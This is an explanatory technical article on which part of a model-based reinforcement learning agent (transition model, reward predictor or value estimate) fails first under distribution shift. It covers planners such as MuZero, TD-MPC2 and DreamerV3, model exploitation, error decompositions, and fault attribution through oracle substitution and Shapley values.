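# Which part of a model-based agent fails first under distribution shift: transition model, reward predictor or value estimate

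## The parts of a model-based agent and how each is trained

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A model-based agent also has a model of its environment, learned or supplied in advance, and uses it to choose actions or to train the policy that chooses them. Such agents play chess and Go at superhuman strength and control simulated robots.

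Most model-based agents contain several neural networks trained side by side. One predicts what happens next, another the immediate reward, and a third how much reward will follow in the long run. Each network is reliable, at best, in situations like those in its training data. When conditions differ from those, which is called distribution shift, the agent's behaviour may get worse. To repair the agent, engineers need to know which network went wrong, but they cannot tell from its behaviour alone. The answer also matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, because some writers expect an AI's knowledge of the world to hold up better in new situations than the objectives it has learned.

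### The decision problem

Researchers usually state the agent's task as a Markov decision process. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, d_0, r, \gamma)$. At each step the world is in a state $s$ from the set $\mathcal{S}$, and the agent picks an action $a$ from the set $\mathcal{A}$. The transition function $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next state, $d_0(s_0)$ gives the probability of each starting state, and $r(s, a)$ gives the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away has about 37 percent of the weight of an immediate one.

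A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ assigns a probability to each action in each state. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return, the discounted sum of rewards:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The value of a state is the return to expect from that state onwards under a given policy. Values obey a recursion, which for a state and action together reads

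$$Q(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\right]$$

The value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. Many agents receive only an observation of the state, such as a camera image.

### One decision, step by step

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes an agent for continuous control, meaning tasks in which actions are quantities such as joint torques. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts it among the strongest model-based agents for such tasks, but describes robustness as an open problem. The agent is a good example to follow because its parts are clearly separate.

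TD-MPC2 has five learned parts. An encoder turns the observation into a compact vector, the latent state $z$. The transition model, also called the dynamics model, takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. The reward predictor estimates the immediate reward for a latent state and an action, and the value estimate gives the total discounted reward from there on. A policy prior proposes actions that are likely to be good. The planner is a hand-written search procedure that calls these networks to compare possible action sequences. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between a "world model" that predicts consequences and a planner that generates and compares candidates, and reports that hand-written planners are still the norm.

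Suppose a walking robot has to choose its next movement and the planner looks three steps ahead with $\gamma = 0.9$. (The numbers here are invented for illustration.) The encoder converts the current observation into $z_0$. The planner takes a candidate sequence of three actions and runs it through the transition model, which yields the imagined states $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$. The reward predictor puts the rewards along the way at 1, 1 and 0, and the value estimate for the last imagined state is 2. The score of the candidate is

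$$1 + 0.9 \times 1 + 0.81 \times 0 + 0.729 \times 2 \approx 3.36$$

A second candidate has predicted rewards of 0, 0 and 1 but ends in a state with an estimated value of 5. It scores about 4.46, so the planner prefers it. The robot carries out the first action of that sequence, takes a new observation and starts again. For a horizon of $H$ steps, the general rule is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(z_h, a_h) + \gamma^H Q(z_H, a_H)$$

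More than four fifths of the winning score comes from the estimated value of a state that the robot has only imagined. If the correct value were 3, the first candidate would be the better choice. The transition model could also cause the same bad movement by predicting the wrong final state, in which case the value of 5 may be correct for the imagined state but irrelevant to the real one.

### Where the training signals come from

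The parts differ in how much of their training signal comes from outside the agent. The environment returns a reward at every step, the agent stores it, and training moves the reward predictor's output towards the stored value.

The transition model usually learns from observed next states. TD-MPC2 encodes the next observation and trains the model to reduce the squared distance between its prediction and that encoding. The target therefore depends on the agent's own encoder, which also changes during training. DreamerV3, described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), adds a decoder that has to reconstruct the original input from the latent state, which ties the latent state more closely to what the sensors recorded.

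*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) trains MuZero's transition model only through the rewards, values and policies that the agent computes from imagined states. Observed next states provide no training signal for the dynamics, as Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The result is a value-equivalent model, which has to give correct rewards and values but can represent everything else in any way.

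Value is harder to learn because the agent cannot observe the long-run total reward when it acts. AlphaZero, the board-game program described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017), learns value from finished games. The rules score the final position as −1, 0 or +1, and that score becomes the training target for every position in the game.

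Where episodes are long or have no natural end, agents rely on bootstrapping: they train the value estimate towards a target that itself contains a value estimate. The target in TD-MPC2 is one observed reward plus a discounted estimate for the next state,

$$q_t = r_t + \gamma\, \bar{Q}(z_{t+1}, p(z_{t+1}))$$

where $p$ is the policy prior and $\bar{Q}$ a slowly updated copy of the value network. MuZero, when it plays Atari video games, adds up ten observed rewards before it brings in an estimate, and that estimate comes from its search. DreamerV3 goes furthest from observation. It starts from a real situation, imagines a trajectory with a prediction horizon of 16 steps, and trains its value estimate (the "critic") on the predicted rewards plus its own predicted values along the way. Hafner and colleagues also train the critic on replayed real trajectories, with a weight of 0.3 against 1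 for the imagined ones, to help where rewards are hard to predict.

Bootstrapping can compound errors, since an overestimate in one state raises the target for the states that lead to it. To limit this, Hansen and colleagues train five value networks and build each target from the lower estimate of two picked at random. Hafner and colleagues pull the critic towards a moving average of its earlier versions. These measures slow the compounding but add no new information about the environment, so a state whose value is rarely or never corrected by real experience can keep an arbitrary, "hallucinated" value.

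The policy prior learns almost entirely from the agent's other estimates. TD-MPC2 trains it to favour actions with a high estimated value, with a bonus for keeping its choices varied. AlphaZero and MuZero train it to imitate the result of the search. DreamerV3 has no separate planner, and its policy network, the "actor", learns from imagined returns. An inflated value estimate can therefore affect behaviour both by raising the score of a candidate plan and, over the course of training, by changing which plans the policy prior proposes.

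### Planning before acting and planning in training

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) follows the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto in distinguishing two uses of a model. In decision-time planning, the agent searches through imagined futures before each action, as the walking robot did. In background planning, the model produces imagined experience, the agent trains a policy on it, and the policy then acts without any search. Dyna, an algorithm from 1991, is the classic example of background planning, and DreamerV3 works the same way.

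Whether an agent plans at decision time or in the background affects how a fault can be traced. Decision-time planning adapts at once when the goal changes, but the model's errors enter the plan again at every step. With background planning, the errors affect behaviour earlier, while the actor is being trained. Once training has stopped, DreamerV3 picks actions from its actor network without lookahead, so a flaw in the reward predictor or the critic can affect behaviour only through what the actor has already learned. Replacing either of them with a perfect version would change nothing until the actor trained again.

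MuZero uses search both to pick actions and to produce training targets. Hamrick and colleagues measured how much each use contributes on eight tasks, scoring a random policy as 0 and the full agent as 100 percent. A variant that looked only one step ahead when computing targets and did not search when acting reached a median of 46.7 percent. Using full search only for training targets raised the median to 68.5 percent, and using search only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7 percent. Much of the benefit of planning was therefore already in MuZero's networks by the time of the test.

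Tree search suits tasks with a limited set of actions. MuZero starts from an encoding of the current situation and runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. In each simulation it descends through the tree of imagined states, preferring actions with a high average value so far, a high probability under the policy prior and few previous visits. When it reaches an untried action, the transition model computes the new state and the networks predict a reward, a value and a policy for it. The search then adds the rewards along the path to the discounted value of the new state and uses this sum to update the running average of every action on the path. After the last simulation, the agent picks a move with probability proportional to how often the search visited it. AlphaZero's search is similar, except that it generates positions using the rules of the game. When it reaches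 a finished game, it uses the true result. MuZero's search can continue past the end of a game, where it relies on the learned value.

Continuous actions can't be listed and searched as a tree, so planners sample them instead. The cross-entropy method (CEM) draws random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, scores each one with the model, refits the distribution to the best few and repeats. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) examines a version that draws 300 sequences per round, keeps the best 30, runs for 30 rounds and uses the mean of the final distribution as the plan. TD-MPC2 uses a related method, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which updates the distribution with a weighted average. TD-MPC2 also takes some candidates from its policy prior and starts each search from the previous step's solution. Both methods are commonly combined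 with replanning, in which the agent executes only the beginning of the plan, observes the outcome and searches again. A third family, gradient-based planning, adjusts the actions directly by following the slope of the score through the transition model.

The four agents differ in which parts their designers supplied and which they left to training.

| Part | AlphaZero (2017) | MuZero (2019) | TD-MPC2 (2023) | DreamerV3 (2025) |
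|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Given: board encoding based on the rules | Learned | Learned | Learned, with a decoder |
| Transition model | Given: rules of the game | Learned, without next-state targets | Learned from encoded next states | Learned from encoded next states |
| Reward predictor | Given: rules score the final position | Learned in Atari; not trained in board games | Learned from observed rewards | Learned from observed rewards |
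| Value estimate | Learned from final results | Learned: bootstrapped in Atari, final results in board games | Learned by bootstrapping | Learned by bootstrapping, mostly on imagined data |
| Policy prior or actor | Learned from search | Learned from search | Learned from the value estimate | Learned from imagined returns |
| Planner when acting | Tree search | Tree search | Sampling (MPPI) | None |

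At one extreme, AlphaZero has exact transitions and scores finished games exactly, so when it misjudges a position, the error must come from the learned value, the learned policy or the limits of the search.

### Kinds of distribution shift

"Distribution shift" covers several different events. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort them by the point at which they enter a single step of interaction. They write the probability of a step as a product,

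$$p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s, o)\; p(s' \mid s, a)\; p(r \mid s, a, s')$$

where $o$ is the observation and $s'$ the next state. A shift has occurred when the mechanism behind at least one factor has changed. Obstacles that move by one cell per step under a fixed rule cause no shift, however much the scene varies. If they begin to move at random, the dynamics have shifted.

Four of the factors concern the environment, and each puts a different strain on the agent. With new starting states, everything the agent has learned may still be true, but it now needs predictions in places where it has little data. Changed dynamics make the transition model wrong even in familiar states, and the value estimate goes out of date along with it, because values depend on what follows. A changed reward leaves the dynamics intact and makes the reward predictor and the value estimate obsolete. Changed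 observations, say from a new camera, strike at the encoder: the world behaves as before, but the planner starts from a misread state. (The remaining factor, the choice of action, shifts when the same policy runs differently, for instance at lower numerical precision.)

Observations alone may not show which of these has happened. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has an accurate camera. After the shift, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera image is mirrored. The agent observes "left" 70 percent of the time in both cases, although two mechanisms have changed, and it can detect the change only by moving. They describe identifying an unknown source of shift from interaction data as an open problem.

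Their taxonomy leaves out gaps in the data, model errors and ordinary policy updates, since none of these changes the environment. This excludes an important case for model-based agents, in which a planner gives the networks inputs unlike their training data even though the environment hasn't changed. Levine and colleagues call the result model exploitation, where optimizing a plan or policy against a learned model favours states and actions for which the model's errors are optimistic. A longer search finds more good candidates, but also more that score well because the model overrates them.

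Tian and colleagues observed this by executing the planner's current plan after every round of CEM. They scored plans by the distance between the predicted outcome and a goal image, with no learned reward or value. On a navigation task called Wall, success peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds and fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the model's predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. Part of that drop came from a defect in the training data, where position labels disagreed with the images. The effect also occurred outside Wall. In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and in the other six on at most 8 percent.

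Earlier work had suggested that CEM avoids this problem. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, compared the model's predicted distance to the goal with the distance reached in the simulator. They found a large and growing gap for gradient-based planning and practically none for CEM. But they measured this on a maze task, PointMaze, where Tian and colleagues also found that CEM lost none of the problems it had solved. The two results therefore agree, and a planner's susceptibility seems to depend heavily on the task and the model.

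Limiting the search to familiar actions helps somewhat. *Back on Track* (2026) describes a planner that samples candidates around an existing policy's actions, which reduced but did not eliminate the exploitation of model errors. Familiar actions can still combine into an unfamiliar sequence. When Tian and colleagues clipped every action to the range of the training data, the share of solved problems that CEM later lost fell from 52 to 37 percent on Wall but stayed at 16 percent on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a block.

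## What it means for one part to fail first

The errors of an agent's transition model, reward predictor and value estimate have no common unit, so comparing their sizes doesn't show which part is weakest. An error in a predicted state may be a distance in metres, or a squared distance in a latent space whose scale depends on the encoder. A reward error is an amount of reward per step, while a value error is an amount of total discounted reward, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ can be a hundred times the reward for a single step.

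Even when two errors are measured in the same unit, the larger one may do less harm. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with true values of 1.0 and 0.8. Model A adds 5 to both and predicts 6.0 and 5.8. Its mean squared error is 25, but the agent still picks the better action. Model B predicts 0.85 and 0.95. Its mean squared error is only 0.0225, and the agent picks the worse action. The choice depends only on which prediction is higher, and adding the same amount to both doesn't change that.

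Model A's error could still do harm if the agent also considered a third action and the model overrated only the first two, because the extra 5 could change which action the agent chooses. The harm an error does therefore depends on which actions the agent compares.

### Accurate models that plan badly

Small errors in a transition model can also reverse an agent's choice. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Dual-Frontier* with a two-step task. The first action leads to a rewarding state with probability $1/2$ and the second with probability $1/2 - \varepsilon/2$, so the first is slightly better. The learned model gets the first probability right but puts the second at $1/2 + \varepsilon/2$. Its largest transition error is $\varepsilon$ in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. An agent that relies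 on this model picks the wrong action, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

The mistake in this example loses little reward. If the reward is $c$, the average loss is $c\varepsilon/2$, which shrinks along with the error. The proof shows that no level of accuracy guarantees the right choice, but it doesn't establish how much reward the wrong choice loses. The loss can be larger over a long task. By the bounds in the same paper, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reward predictor is exact, a transition error of up to $\varepsilon$ per step can distort the predicted return of a fifty-step plan by as much as $1{,}225\,\varepsilon$.

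Zhu and colleagues also construct the opposite case. Each next state has two features, one that determines the reward and one that has no effect. The learned model always gets the second feature wrong, so its total variation error is 1, the largest possible. Every policy still has the same value in the model as in the world.

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the gap between accuracy and control "objective mismatch": the transition model is trained to predict the next state, but the agent uses it to earn reward. The paper compared accuracy and reward for 1,000 models of cartpole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. Higher accuracy tended to go with higher reward on data from expert behaviour, but there was no clear trend on data that covered the whole range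 of states.

They then took a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the accuracy. The reward fell to 98 while the measured accuracy rose slightly. This worst-case search shows that such models exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, pointed out that an agent may itself seek out a model's errors, which is called model exploitation, or may happen to avoid all the errors of an inaccurate model. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that the mismatch between accuracy and reward is often tolerable while the task stays the same but becomes critical when the environment changes.

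More recent experiments control where the errors fall. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, used a small grid world in which the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six features of the state, such as the positions of the agent and the key, are relevant to the task, and six are distractions. The planner had the true reward and an exact table of values, so only transition errors could spoil its choices. Two models differed by 1 percent in total error, but one reached the goal in 97 percent of episodes and the other in 37 percent, because the first had its noise almost entirely on the distractions and the second mainly on the relevant features. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error on the relevant features.

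The task determines which features are relevant. In a second task in the same grid world, a colour marker that had been a distraction determined which of two goals was safe, and the ranking of the models changed. A change of reward can therefore make a harmless flaw in the transition model serious, even though the model and the dynamics stay the same. The reward predictor is then out of date, but correcting it may not be enough to restore the agent's performance, because the flaw in the transition model remains.

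One-step accuracy can also be a poor guide to how well a model makes long plans. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tested three trained versions of LeWorldModel, a latent world model, on TwoRoom, where a point has to move between two rooms through a door. The largest one-step error was seven times the smallest. The more accurate versions succeeded more often when goals were nearby, but when goals were distant, the two most accurate ended up farther from the goal than random actions did, and the least accurate planned best. Each version came from a single training run, so the order might change with another run.

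### Shared and action-relative error

Models A and B differ in the kind of error they make. Model A's error is the same for every action, while model B's differs from one action to the next. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, measure these two kinds separately in latent world models. They restore a simulator to the same starting state again and again and run a different action sequence each time. For sequence $j$, let $p_j$ be the predicted final latent state and $z_j$ the encoding of what really happened, with $\bar p$ and $\bar z$ as the averages over all $K$ sequences. The mean squared error then splits exactly into two parts:

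$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \|p_j - z_j\|^2 = \underbrace{\|\bar p - \bar z\|^2}_{\text{shared}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \|(p_j - \bar p) - (z_j - \bar z)\|^2}_{\text{action-relative}}$$

In the two-action example, the formula gives model A a shared error of 25 and an action-relative error of 0. Model B's errors are 0 and 0.0225, respectively.

As in the experiments by Tian and colleagues, the planners use only the predicted distance to the goal, here squared, so the study compares two kinds of error within the transition model's predictions. A shared error can affect the ranking under this score, unlike in the two-action example, because it changes the gap between the scores of candidates $i$ and $j$ by $2\langle \bar p - \bar z,\, p_i - p_j\rangle$. It can reorder the candidates unless it is at right angles to all the differences between them, in which case it changes no ranking, whatever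 its size.

The main experiment covered four model families (PLDM, PreJEPA, DINO-WM and DreamerV3) on four tasks: TwoRoom, Cube, PushT (pushing a T-shaped block) and Reacher (moving a two-jointed arm). Each task had 256 new starting states, and LeWorldModel's CEM planner proposed 300 candidate action sequences for each state. Min and colleagues scored the candidates once after correcting only the shared error and once after correcting only the action-relative error. They then checked how well each set of scores ranked the candidates by their true physical distance from the goal, and how close the 30 best-scored candidates actually came to it.

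The shared error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting the smaller, action-relative error improved both measures more, even though it left more total error. The six were PreJEPA on PushT, TwoRoom and Reacher, DINO-WM on Reacher, and DreamerV3 on PushT and TwoRoom. In these six, rank correlation was 0.14 to 0.29 higher than after correcting the shared error. In a seventh combination, DINO-WM on PushT, correcting the action-relative error also gave better decisions, but the two errors were too close in size to rank. In the other nine, on at least one measure, neither correction was clearly better. Correcting the shared error was not clearly better in any of the 16.

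In an earlier run with 64 starts per task, the shared error made up 92 percent of the total for DINO-WM on Reacher. Removing all of it barely changed the rank correlation, from 0.633 to 0.635. Removing the remaining 8 percent raised it to 0.836.

However, correcting the shared error requires only one true average per start, whereas correcting the action-relative error requires the true differences among all 300 candidates. The comparison therefore shows which perfect correction would help more, but not which would be easier to achieve by training. The relative size of the two errors also depends on the candidates. In a separate test with only four action sequences per start, the action-relative error was larger in 15 of 16 combinations. The results probably differ because the 300 candidates came from the last round of a search and resembled one another more.

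The preference reversed in another study, on LeWorldModel itself. Min and colleagues took the 30 candidates that scored best after each correction, averaged their actions and executed the result in the simulator, from 64 starts per task. Correcting the shared error led to better outcomes on PushT and, after they fixed a mismatch in image rendering, on Reacher. TwoRoom and Cube showed no clear difference. The shared correction also looked better on PushT and Reacher when they assessed the 30 candidates one by one, so averaging the actions did not create the preference. The two studies differ in their models, candidate pools and measures of success, and the results do not show which difference matters.

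Another kind of fault remained even after correcting the whole prediction. Replacing LeWorldModel's predicted outcomes with encodings of the real ones raised the rank correlation from 0.464 to 0.975 on Reacher and from 0.193 to 0.631 on PushT, but only from 0.020 to 0.033 on Cube. The other four model families did no better on Cube. Even a perfect transition model would not have helped on that task, because distance in the latent space did not reflect the block's distance from its goal.

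Better rankings of a fixed set of candidates also do not necessarily produce better behaviour, so an engineer has to measure the return to know whether a part's errors matter. In 72 training runs on LeWorldModel, some training objectives reduced the action-relative error, but none clearly improved success over ordinary further training when the planner ran freely. On Reacher, one objective cut this error by 8.4 percent while success changed by −2.3 percentage points, with an interval from −8.1 to 3.5.

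### How planning depth divides the error

For agents that also have a reward predictor and a value estimate, it is possible to express all three kinds of error in units of return. Suppose the agent evaluates a fixed sequence of actions in a deterministic environment. Its $n$-step planning estimate is the score from the walking-robot example, with $\hat V$ for the value estimate:

$$\hat G_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i\, \hat r(\hat s_i, a_i) + \gamma^n\, \hat V(\hat s_n)$$

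Hats mark learned or predicted quantities. The correct estimate $G_n$ has the same form with the true states, rewards and values. The difference $\hat G_n - G_n$ is the sum of three terms:

$$\text{reward error} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i \left[\hat r(\hat s_i, a_i) - r(\hat s_i, a_i)\right]$$

$$\text{terminal-value error} = \gamma^n \left[\hat V(\hat s_n) - V(\hat s_n)\right]$$

$$\text{transition error} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i \left[r(\hat s_i, a_i) - r(s_i, a_i)\right] + \gamma^n \left[V(\hat s_n) - V(s_n)\right]$$

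The transition term is the error left when the rewards and values are correct for the imagined states, but the model imagined the wrong states. In the walking robot example, the value estimate was 5 and the correct value of the imagined state was 3, so the terminal-value error is $0.729 \times 2 \approx 1.46$. The terms can have opposite signs and cancel out.

This way of dividing the error is partly a matter of convention. It measures the errors of the reward predictor and the value estimate at the imagined states, including states that a better transition model would never have predicted. One could instead measure them at the real states and assign the rest of the error to the transition model. The two methods give similar results when imagined and real states are close, but may give very different results under a large shift.

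Planning depth changes the weights. If the reward is always 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total return is 100, and the part that comes after step $n$ is $100 \times 0.99^n$. The terminal value thus carries 95 percent of the return at $n = 5$ and 61 percent at $n = 50$. Now suppose that the reward predictor and the value estimate are both 10 percent too high. At five steps, the value estimate adds 9.5 to the score and the reward predictor adds 0.5. At fifty steps the figures are 6.1 and 3.9. The networks and their relative errors are the same, but the value estimate looks nineteen times as harmful as the reward predictor in one case and less than twice as harmful in the other. (With rewards that come only at the end, as in chess, the terminal value carries everything until the plan reaches the end of the game.)

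Longer plans depend less on the value estimate but give transition errors more steps to accumulate. Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020), in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound on how much return an agent can lose through each kind of error. At $\gamma = 0.99$, with costs that vary by at most 1 per step and values by at most 100, the bound multiplies the value error by about 39 for a five-step plan and by about 3 for a fifty-step plan. The multiplier on the model's per-step error in transitions and costs rises by about a quarter between the two. These are worst-case figures for a fixed error per step, but a learned model's error may grow as the imagined states move away from the training data.

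*HaM-World* (2026) tested the trade-off by varying only the planning horizon of a trained agent. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, return on three of the tasks was 8.8 to 85.8 percent lower than at the agent's usual horizon of 6, which the paper attributes to compounding prediction errors. Someone who tested this agent only at 20 steps might well blame the transition model. TD-MPC2, by contrast, normally plans only three steps ahead and relies mostly on its value estimate.

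That estimate can be far off. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns its policy prior actually earned and found errors of 15 percent on a simple hopping robot, 231 percent on a trotting dog and 2,159 percent on a running humanoid. TD-MPC2 does poorly on many humanoid tasks but well on some other tasks where it clearly overestimates value. Lin and colleagues attribute the good performance to the discounting of the terminal value, which reduces the planner's dependence on it by a factor of at least $\gamma^{H-1}$ compared with an agent that doesn't plan ahead. With three steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, however, that factor is 0.98, so the guaranteed reduction is only about 2 percent. Another possible explanation is that the overestimate raises all candidates about equally, as model A's does.

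Their analysis, which builds on a theorem from *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020), also has a separate term for the planner's failure to find the best sequence of actions. Some lost return may therefore come from the planner rather than from any of the learned parts.

### A definition by repair

We have to compare the parts by how much return repairing each one recovers, because neither the size of an error nor its share of the score shows how much return is lost to it. From here on, the part that fails first is the one whose repair is the first to recover a stated amount of return as the shift grows.

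In symbols, let $J(\delta)$ be the agent's return under a shift of size $\delta$, and $J_k(\delta)$ its return when part $k$ gives correct answers and everything else stays the same. Replacing a part in this way is called oracle substitution. For a threshold $\tau$, part $k$ fails at

$$\delta_k = \min\{\delta : J_k(\delta) - J(\delta) \ge \tau\}$$

and the part with the smallest $\delta_k$ fails first. If a repair already helps in familiar conditions, that gain has to come off the total, since the shift did not cause it.

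The following invented figures show how this works for a walking robot that has to carry more and more weight.

| Extra weight | Return without repair | With correct transitions | With correct rewards | With correct values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 90 | 93 | 91 | 101 |
| 20% | 70 | 85 | 72 | 78 |
| 30% | 40 | 75 | 52 | 46 |

If the threshold is 10 points, the value estimate fails first, because correcting it recovers 11 points at 10 percent extra weight. The transition model follows at 20 percent and the reward predictor at 30 percent. If the threshold is 15 points, the transition model fails first. By 30 percent extra weight, correcting the transition model recovers 35 points and correcting the value estimate only 6, since a correct value helps little when the predicted state is wrong. An answer therefore needs to include the kind of shift, the threshold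 and the planning depth.

This is different from asking which part goes wrong first in time. In an imagined rollout, the transition model has to produce a state before the other networks can evaluate it, so its errors usually come first. That order is a poor guide to how much harm the errors do. A robot that steps onto ice may immediately mispredict its next position but lose nothing if the same movement is still the best one. Timing also can't separate the transition model from the value estimate when the dynamics change, because both go out of date at the same moment.

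The definition calls for an intervention because records of a failure may not show which part caused it. Zhu and colleagues divide lost return into the loss that would remain if the same decision procedure had a correct world model, and the effect of the model's errors. The second quantity can be negative, since errors sometimes cancel out and a repair can make the agent worse. They construct pairs of worlds that produce identical records over any number of episodes, although the whole loss comes from the decision procedure in one and from the model in the other. The worlds differ only in what would happen after actions the agent never tries. In 400 such pairs, attribution from the records alone was right 50.25 percent of the time, no better than chance, while attribution with targeted tests of the untried actions was right every time.

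## Finding the faulty part by substituting correct ones

To apply the definition by repair, an experimenter puts a correct part into the agent and measures the return again. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) did this with a simpler system that captioned photographs. One part detected objects and activities, a second composed candidate sentences, and a third ranked them. No perfect version of any part existed, so crowd workers corrected a part's output by hand and the system continued from the corrected output. The gain was 18 percent from correcting the detector, 3 percent from correcting the sentences and 27 percent from correcting the ranking. The designers had expected work on the detector to help more than work on the ranking.

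### Correct parts and borrowed parts

Oracle substitution is a causal intervention that changes only one part, so it can separate the effects of parts that fail together, such as a transition model and a value estimate that are both poor in unfamiliar states. The gain in return measures how much this agent loses to the part's errors with this planner and under this shift. It doesn't show that training could produce a part good enough to recover that return.

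A component swap replaces one part of an agent with the same part from another trained agent. Suppose one robot trained on dry ground and another on ice, and the first keeps falling on ice. The experimenter gives it the second robot's transition model. If it recovers, at least some of the fault was in its original transition model, and training on ice is enough to repair that fault. The reverse swap tests whether the fault moves with the part. If it does, the second robot should start falling on ice when it gets the first one's transition model. But a borrowed part can be better and still have errors, so if a swap brings no gain, the donor may have the same flaw.

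In *pico-WAM*, Pandya (2026) tested a small agent that pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The agent uses its transition model in two steps. It runs its policy forward through imagined states to propose a plan, and then it predicts and scores the outcomes of 256 candidates, most of them variations on a plan. Across 15 training runs, Pandya replaced the learned model with the simulator in either step, in both or in neither. When the simulator predicted the outcomes to be scored, the block covered 12.2 percentage points more of the target, and every run improved. Using the simulator only for the proposals brought no detectable gain. Errors in the same model can therefore harm performance in one step without doing so in another. The agent computed its scores with a known geometric formula, so no learned reward or value could have been at fault.

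### A worked example with three parts

Three parts give eight combinations to test. In this invented example, a robot earns 100 in familiar conditions and 40 after a shift.

| Parts replaced with correct ones | Return |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Transition model (T) | 45 |
| Reward predictor (R) | 42 |
| Value estimate (V) | 60 |
| T and R | 50 |
| T and V | 85 |
| R and V | 65 |
| T, R and V | 100 |

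The gain from repairing the transition model depends on which other parts are already correct, so testing it alone can make it seem unimportant. Repairing it alone gains 5 points, while repairing it last, when rewards and values are already correct, gains 35, raising the return from 65 to 100. As long as the value estimate is wrong, the robot predicts the next states correctly and then misjudges them. Correcting the value estimate alone gains 20 points, and correcting both parts gains 45, so 20 points appear only when both are correct.

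The Shapley value, from game theory, is a standard way to divide such joint gains. Each part's share is the extra gain when it is repaired, averaged over every possible order of repairs.

| Order of repair | T adds | R adds | V adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, R, V | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| T, V, R | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| R, T, V | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| R, V, T | 35 | 2 | 23 |
| V, T, R | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| V, R, T | 35 | 5 | 20 |
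| Average | 18.8 | 7.3 | 33.8 |

Before rounding, the three shares add up to 60, the whole of the lost return. In general, with $J(S)$ for the return when the parts in the set $S$ are correct and $n$ for the number of parts, the share of part $k$ is

$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \not\ni k} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[J(S \cup \{k\}) - J(S)\right]$$

Repairing the transition model adds 5, 8, 25 or 35 points, depending on which parts have already been repaired, and its share of 18.8 points is the average over the six orders. More than half of that share comes from splitting equally with the value estimate the 20 points that repairing both adds beyond the sum of their separate gains. In another robot, the three repairs might add 18.8, 7.3 and 33.8 points in any order. The shares would be identical, but fixing only the transition model would gain almost four times as much as in the first robot. Although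 the value estimate has the larger share, the transition model adds more in three of the six orders. An engineer deciding what to repair should therefore use the table of returns. If only one repair is possible, it should be the value estimate. If two are possible, they should be the value estimate and the transition model, which together recover 45 of the 60 points.

The definition in the previous section counts each repair on its own, so at a threshold of 10 points only the value estimate has failed here. If we instead started with three correct parts and made one faulty, the loss would be 35 points for the transition model, 15 for the reward predictor and 50 for the value estimate, so all three would count as failed. Wang and colleagues ran this second kind of test in a grid world, adding noise only to the transitions, in 48 combinations of strength and type. Success held steady as long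 as rounding to the nearest grid cell absorbed the noise on the relevant features, and collapsed once it no longer did.

### Replacements that do not fit

A correct part can make a system worse if the other parts have adapted to the faulty one or can't use the correction. For one photograph that Nushi and colleagues describe, the detector wrongly listed a computer. After a worker removed it from the list, the sentence-writing part had to describe a teddy bear wearing glasses. It rated that as unlikely and wrote about a person instead, making the caption less accurate than before.

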